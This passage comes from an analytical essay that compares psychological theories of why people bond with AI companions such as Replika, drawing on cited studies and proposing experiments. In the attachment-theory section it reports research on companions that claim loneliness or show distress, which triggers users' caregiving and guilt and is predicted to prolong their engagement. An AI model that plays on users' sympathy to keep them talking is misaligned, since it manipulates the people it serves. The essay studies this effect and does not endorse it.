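In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged relevant to teenagers. They suggest that three things make an AI relationship seem reciprocal: replies that depend on what the user says, continuity over time, and the sense of a recognisable someone. Deleting the history destroys the continuity, and changing the language model can remove the recognisable someone, even if the new model's replies fit what the user says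 just as well. Knowing that the AI was artificial did not prevent grief or guilt. Because the researchers selected material about attachment and distress, the posts can't show how common such reactions are.

These losses are evidence against the idea that the channel alone produces the attachment, but they don't prove that a feedback loop does. People also grieve when a long-running television series replaces an actor, though the actor never responded to them. Replika's update also removed an activity that many users valued, which may explain some of the anger.

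With a voice companion, it's harder to say what has stayed the same. An interviewee whose app removed voice notes said it felt as if her partner had "had his vocal cords cut". The company had changed the channel and may have left the persona and the language model untouched, but she felt that it had injured her partner. People recognise each other by voice, so a new synthetic voice may seem like a new person even if every word is the same.

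Replika later restored the feature for existing users. If anyone had measured those users' closeness to their companions every week, the removal and return would have been an unusually informative natural experiment. Many people would be sorry to lose their companions even if they weren't so close to them. In the survey for *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, regret at the idea of Character.AI's chatbots disappearing averaged 5.01 out of 7, while feeling out of touch after a while without them averaged 3.59.

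### The half that nobody measured

None of these studies tracked both the user's regard and the companion's behaviour over time. Hwang and colleagues came closest, but they report how participants rated Study Bot, not whether its replies became warmer. Without that information, we can't tell whether the companion changed or the user just saw it differently.

The omission is surprising because a companion is much easier to observe than a person. Its side of every conversation passes through a computer, so researchers could ask judges to rate each week's replies without seeing what the user had said. For a voice companion, the judges could listen to recordings, as they did in 1977. The ratings would at least show whether the replies grew warmer as the user's regard rose.

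Showing that responsiveness matters would take an experiment. Researchers could pair users and let one person's companion become warmer or cooler in response to that person. The other person's companion would change in the same way at the same times, whatever its own user said. Both people would receive equal warmth, but only one would influence it. If they were equally attached after several months, the warmth would be enough to explain the attachment, and the feedback loop would explain little of it.

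## Other explanations of the same attachment

If researchers ran that experiment and found that users became more attached to companions that responded to them, the result would support the feedback part of Walther's model, but it would equally support several simpler theories. People also grow attached to dogs, newsreaders and strangers who listen well, and these attachments can be explained without the hyperpersonal model. The model is worth using for AI companions only if it predicts something that those theories don't.

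### Manners without thinking

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, review experiments in which people applied social rules to computers without thinking about it. Participants stereotyped computers by gender, were polite to them and returned their favours. Nass and Moon argue that anthropomorphism, a belief that the machine has human qualities, can't explain these results. *Talking body* describes related work in which people preferred computers that flattered them.

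The "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory holds that people respond socially to computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, sets out the usual explanation. Until recently, only living creatures behaved socially, so human brains evolved fast, automatic reactions to social behaviour and no separate ones for machines that imitate it. On this account, users will respond socially to a companion that takes turns, thanks them and has a voice, whatever they believe about it.

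Heyselaar also repeated one of the theory's founding experiments. In the 1994 original, a computer taught people some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. People who then evaluated it on the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from people who used a different computer, as if the first group were being polite to it. Heyselaar tested 132 people, compared with 20 in the original comparison, and both groups gave an average score of 5.7.

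Heyselaar concludes that the effect may occur only with new technology. But a score of 5.7 is about as high as the polite group's in 1994, so the participants may have been polite in both rooms. Heyselaar acknowledges that they might have assumed the two computers were connected.

If novelty is the explanation, warmth towards companions should fade as people get used to them, and the theory would poorly explain bonds that last for years. Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people's ratings of a chatbot's likability, and of their intimacy with it, fell with each conversation. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) raises a similar objection to the theory, that responding socially to a machine doesn't explain why some exchanges become intimate.

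### The newsreader who can't answer

In a 1956 essay about radio and television personalities, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial interaction, a one-sided sense of contact with a media figure. AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction* gives the example of a viewer who talks back to a nightly newsreader, misses them on days off and may grieve when they retire. Repeated exposure to a familiar voice and manner creates the bond.

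This theory easily explains how people can love a companion while knowing what it is, since viewers know that a newsreader can't see them. It also implies that people can become attached to a companion that doesn't remember them, because newsreaders don't remember their viewers.

The obvious objection is that companions answer. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) argues that this changes the dynamics but not the underlying asymmetry, because the user gives social standing to a system that can't return it. This may be right, but it makes the theory less informative, because a theory about people who never answer can't predict how being answered might affect the bond.

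### Feeling understood

Psychologists use the term "perceived partner responsiveness" for the sense that someone understands, validates and cares about you. According to this account, intimacy grows when one person reveals something and the other responds well, and neither has to hide or imagine anything.

*Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this on chatbots. In the first, 163 people in Italy chatted by text for eight minutes about anything they liked. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to be warm and empathetic (the "relational" version) and another to be factual and unemotional. A third kept its default manner. People felt closer to the relational version than to the other two, and found it more humanlike and empathetic. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with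 AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the default version performed much like the factual one.

The second experiment, with 158 people, compared the relational and factual styles and also varied whether the chatbot made small talk or asked deep questions adapted from the Fast Friends Procedure, which Kleinert and colleagues also used. The relational style again made people feel closer to the chatbot, and it had a larger effect than the type of question. Deep questions increased closeness only indirectly. They led people to disclose more, those who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it.

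Only the first link in that chain was tested with random assignment. People who liked the chatbot for some other reason might have both confided in it more and judged it more responsive. The relational style also made the chatbot seem both more humanlike and more caring, so the experiments can't separate the effect of feeling understood from that of attributing a mind to the chatbot.

These results are consistent with the hyperpersonal model, but they can also be explained without it. Everyone typed, so every group was missing the same cues, and missing cues alone can't explain differences between the groups. A defender of the model could say that the relational chatbot presented itself more favourably and that users filled in the missing information, but the responsiveness account requires only that people like kind replies.

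Other research suggests that tone matters. Folk, Yu and Dunn, in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, had 801 people share good news with a supportive or less supportive partner. The partner's style affected how participants felt afterwards, but whether they thought the partner was a human or a chatbot did not. *Mind the Style* (2026) found that a friendly chatbot satisfied users more than a direct one even when they had a task to do, though it raised completion rates only among women. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) cites a month-long study by Bickmore and Picard in which a system's deliberate efforts to build a relationship affected users' liking, trust and willingness to continue.

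### Comfort, and somebody to look after

Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between infants and their caregivers. It holds that stress makes people seek out someone they think will protect them. An attachment has four usual signs: people try to stay close to the other person, are distressed by separation, turn to them for comfort, and get enough security from them to go out and do other things.

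De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that companion users show all four signs. In one study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and only a pet more than their companion. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, which suggests that they were thinking of more than the loss of a good product. De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for the fourth sign is the weakest.

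People also form attachments to objects and celebrities, as De Freitas points out, so the partner need not be conscious or even aware of the person who is attached. This answers the objection in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* that attachment theory assumes a conscious human partner. A more serious problem is that the four signs show that a bond is an attachment but not what caused it. De Freitas says people become attached because companions combine features that other attachment figures have only in part, including constant availability, empathy and validation. However, empathy and validation are equally part of the responsiveness account.

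The theory is more distinctive in proposing a second system, caregiving, which motivates people to protect someone who seems distressed. A companion that says it is lonely can activate both systems, so a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need them. This explains the guilt of Replika users who thought they had neglected their companion. It can also explain why some participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues liked a companion less but missed it more. De Freitas predicts that the more attached users are, the longer a companion's displays of distress will keep them talking.

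### Does it matter whether somebody is home?

People may also bond with a companion because they think it has a mind. Psychologists divide this perception into agency, such as the ability to plan and remember, and experience, such as the ability to feel pain or joy.

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) tested the idea on 46 people recruited at places such as fairs, shops and a museum. Only two regularly used an AI companion. Everyone chatted for 15 minutes with the same Replika, called Jackie. Beforehand, half read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", while the others read that it was a program with neither.

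Participants then rated Jackie's potential as a companion on two seven-point scales, one for feeling bonded and in step with it and one for feeling inspired or improved by it. The description affected only the bonding scale (p = .04). Banks and Li give the difference as 0.42 points, but their other statistics imply a gap of about 0.84. Even people who read the favourable description rated the potential for bonding below the middle of the scale.

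The description mentioned a mind, but it also promised "a warm personality that naturally offers meaningful social connections", which is close to what the bonding scale measured. It also isn't clear that the descriptions changed what many participants believed about Jackie. When participants described Jackie in their own words, the two groups referred to a mind about equally often, although many said they couldn't tell.

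Participants' beliefs before they met Jackie provide some further support. Those who thought AI could feel tended to see more potential for bonding, while those who thought it could think and plan tended to see more potential for inspiration. But these are correlations in a small sample, and a first impression of a companion's potential is very different from attachment.

The hyperpersonal model can also explain the main result. The description, like the flattering profile in Walther's interview experiment, is a first clue that affects how people interpret everything after it. Mind perception theory is more specific about what people infer from that clue.

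### Putting the theories in order

In January 2026, Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026), in *AI-RP*, proposed the AI relationship process framework, which arranges several of these ideas in four steps:

1. **The chatbot's characteristics.** These include how many social cues it gives, whether it can respond and how reliably it does so.
2. **The user's perceptions.** Users react automatically to humanlike cues, as Nass and Moon would expect, while also knowing that the chatbot is artificial. Either response can dominate at a given moment, as with an optical illusion.
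3. **Communication.** The framework measures the range of topics, how much users disclose, how often and how long they talk, and whether they address the chatbot as a partner or a tool.
4. **The relationship.** Repeated exchanges lead users to expect understanding and support, and this can develop into attachment.

The third step addresses a weakness in the research. In questionnaires, researchers often ask users whether their conversations feel mutual and whether the chatbot is like a friend, then use the combined answers to predict attachment. Rupprechter and colleagues argue that this measures the relationship twice. They cite work in which the association between interaction and attachment fell from .73 to about .20 when researchers instead measured what users did.

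The order of the steps is less certain. In the second experiment by Telari and colleagues, people disclosed first and then found the chatbot responsive, so communication shaped perception. Hwang and colleagues' survey also gave some support to more than one order. Rupprechter and colleagues accept that later steps may affect earlier ones, and present the framework for others to test.

They list the hyperpersonal model among theories that offer valuable but mostly partial insights. They still prefer it and Walther's earlier social information processing theory to parasocial theory, because chatbots, unlike newsreaders, reply to people.

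That is a good reason to reject a purely one-sided theory, but a weaker reason to adopt Walther's. His model also needs a sender with something to hide, and Rupprechter and colleagues say that a chatbot arguably has no self to disclose. They borrow Horton and Wohl's idea of an illusion of mutuality to describe what users feel. In their framework, extra social cues make a chatbot seem more social, whereas Walther's model explains how fewer cues can help.

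### Where the theories disagree

The table shows how each account predicts five changes would affect a user's closeness or attachment to a companion. Most entries are inferences from the proposed mechanisms, since few of these theories were developed with companions in mind.

| Account | "AI" label | Adding voice | Removing memory | User designs the partner | Less information about the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
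| Automatic social rules | No change | Stronger | Little change | No change | Weaker if social cues go too |
| One-sided bonds | Little change | Stronger | Little change | Unclear | Weaker |
| Responsiveness | No change if users still feel understood | No change unless replies improve | Weaker | Stronger if replies suit the user better | No change |
| Attachment theory | Little change | Stronger if the voice comforts | Weaker | Stronger if the partner is more dependable | Unclear |
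| Mind perception | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker | Unclear |
| Hyperpersonal model | Depends on what the label suggests | Weaker | Weaker over many conversations | Stronger | Stronger after a good first impression |
| **Tested?** | **Yes, with mixed results** | **Yes, no significant effect on dependence** | **Partly, using videos of a robot** | **Not by experiment** | **Only between people, with mixed results** |

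The AI label reduced closeness in the study by Kleinert and colleagues, and Yin, Jia and Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard* found that it made people feel less heard. A purely automatic response can't explain these results. But Folk and colleagues found no effect of the label in a larger sample, which is some evidence against the view that people have to see a mind in their partner to feel close to it.

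Voice should be a good way to distinguish the theories, because only Walther's original model predicts that it weakens the bond. The MIT and OpenAI trial did not find that voice reduced dependence, but it was poorly suited to detecting such an effect.

*Not Forgotten* (Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of memory using a talking robot head called Kim. People first gave details such as their favourite comfort food. A week later, 43 of them watched two videos of Kim answering the same six prompts, one with access to those details and one without. Kim suggested ordering pizza when it had no memory of the viewer, but with memory it might suggest ramen and mention that this was the viewer's go-to comfort meal.

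Memory made Kim seem more sociable (d = 0.60, where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect), and viewers did not find the robot any creepier. This supports the explanations in which being known matters. Similarly, one of the women interviewed by Chen and Hiniker took it as a sign that her companion genuinely cared when he brought up small details from days or weeks before. However, Kim's viewers never spoke to the robot, and they may have preferred a suggestion that suited them. A third video, in which Kim happened to suggest ramen without mentioning the earlier answer, would have helped to separate the effect of being remembered from the effect of a suitable suggestion.

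Some users might prefer a companion that forgets, because one that keeps bringing up their worst week may be attentive without being comforting. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), some people who had built their own supportive chatbots wanted a complete record of their conversations, while others wanted to delete parts of it. One suggested blocking certain memories for a while and restoring them later.

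The evidence on designing a partner comes from users' accounts. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people could adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders. Seeing the chatbot as a partner encouraged them to move it closer to their ideal, so the bond may have led to the customisation as well as resulted from it. Mind perception theory predicts that too much control will backfire, because a partner that has to follow its settings seems less like someone with a will of their own. This seems to have been the experience of users in *The AI Amplifier Effect* who emptied their prompts to get an independent partner.

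### Where the hyperpersonal model is needed

Rival theories can explain several of the findings covered so far with fewer assumptions, because they do not depend on what the chatbot was hiding or what the user imagined. Attachment theory predicts that people will grieve when an update changes their companion, whether or not they had idealised it. Social rules are enough to explain why people said a polite goodbye to a chatbot that had just pretended to grab their arm.

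Walther's hyperpersonal model is more useful for explaining changes in the user. Attachment theory might predict that a companion makes someone more confident by giving them a secure base. The hyperpersonal model allows for another route, an identity shift that begins when the user acts confident. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving all users equally supportive companions and asking some to play a confident character and others to talk as themselves. If the secure base produces the change, both groups should gain about the same amount of confidence.

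The hyperpersonal model's most distinctive prediction is that knowing less about a partner can make people like them more. Researchers could test this by giving all participants a companion with the same voice and language model. Half would know only its name, and the others would also get a photograph and a detailed but unremarkable life story. Within each group, participants would be randomly assigned a delightful or slightly irritating first conversation, after which the companion would behave identically for everyone.

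If Walther is right, people who know only the companion's name have more gaps to fill with their first impression than people who also know its life story. They should therefore end up liking it more after a good first conversation and less after a bad one. If the liking comes from responsiveness instead, the first conversation should still matter, but there is no reason for the life story to change its effect. If the life story made no difference, the companion's manner would be enough to explain the liking, without the user's imagination.
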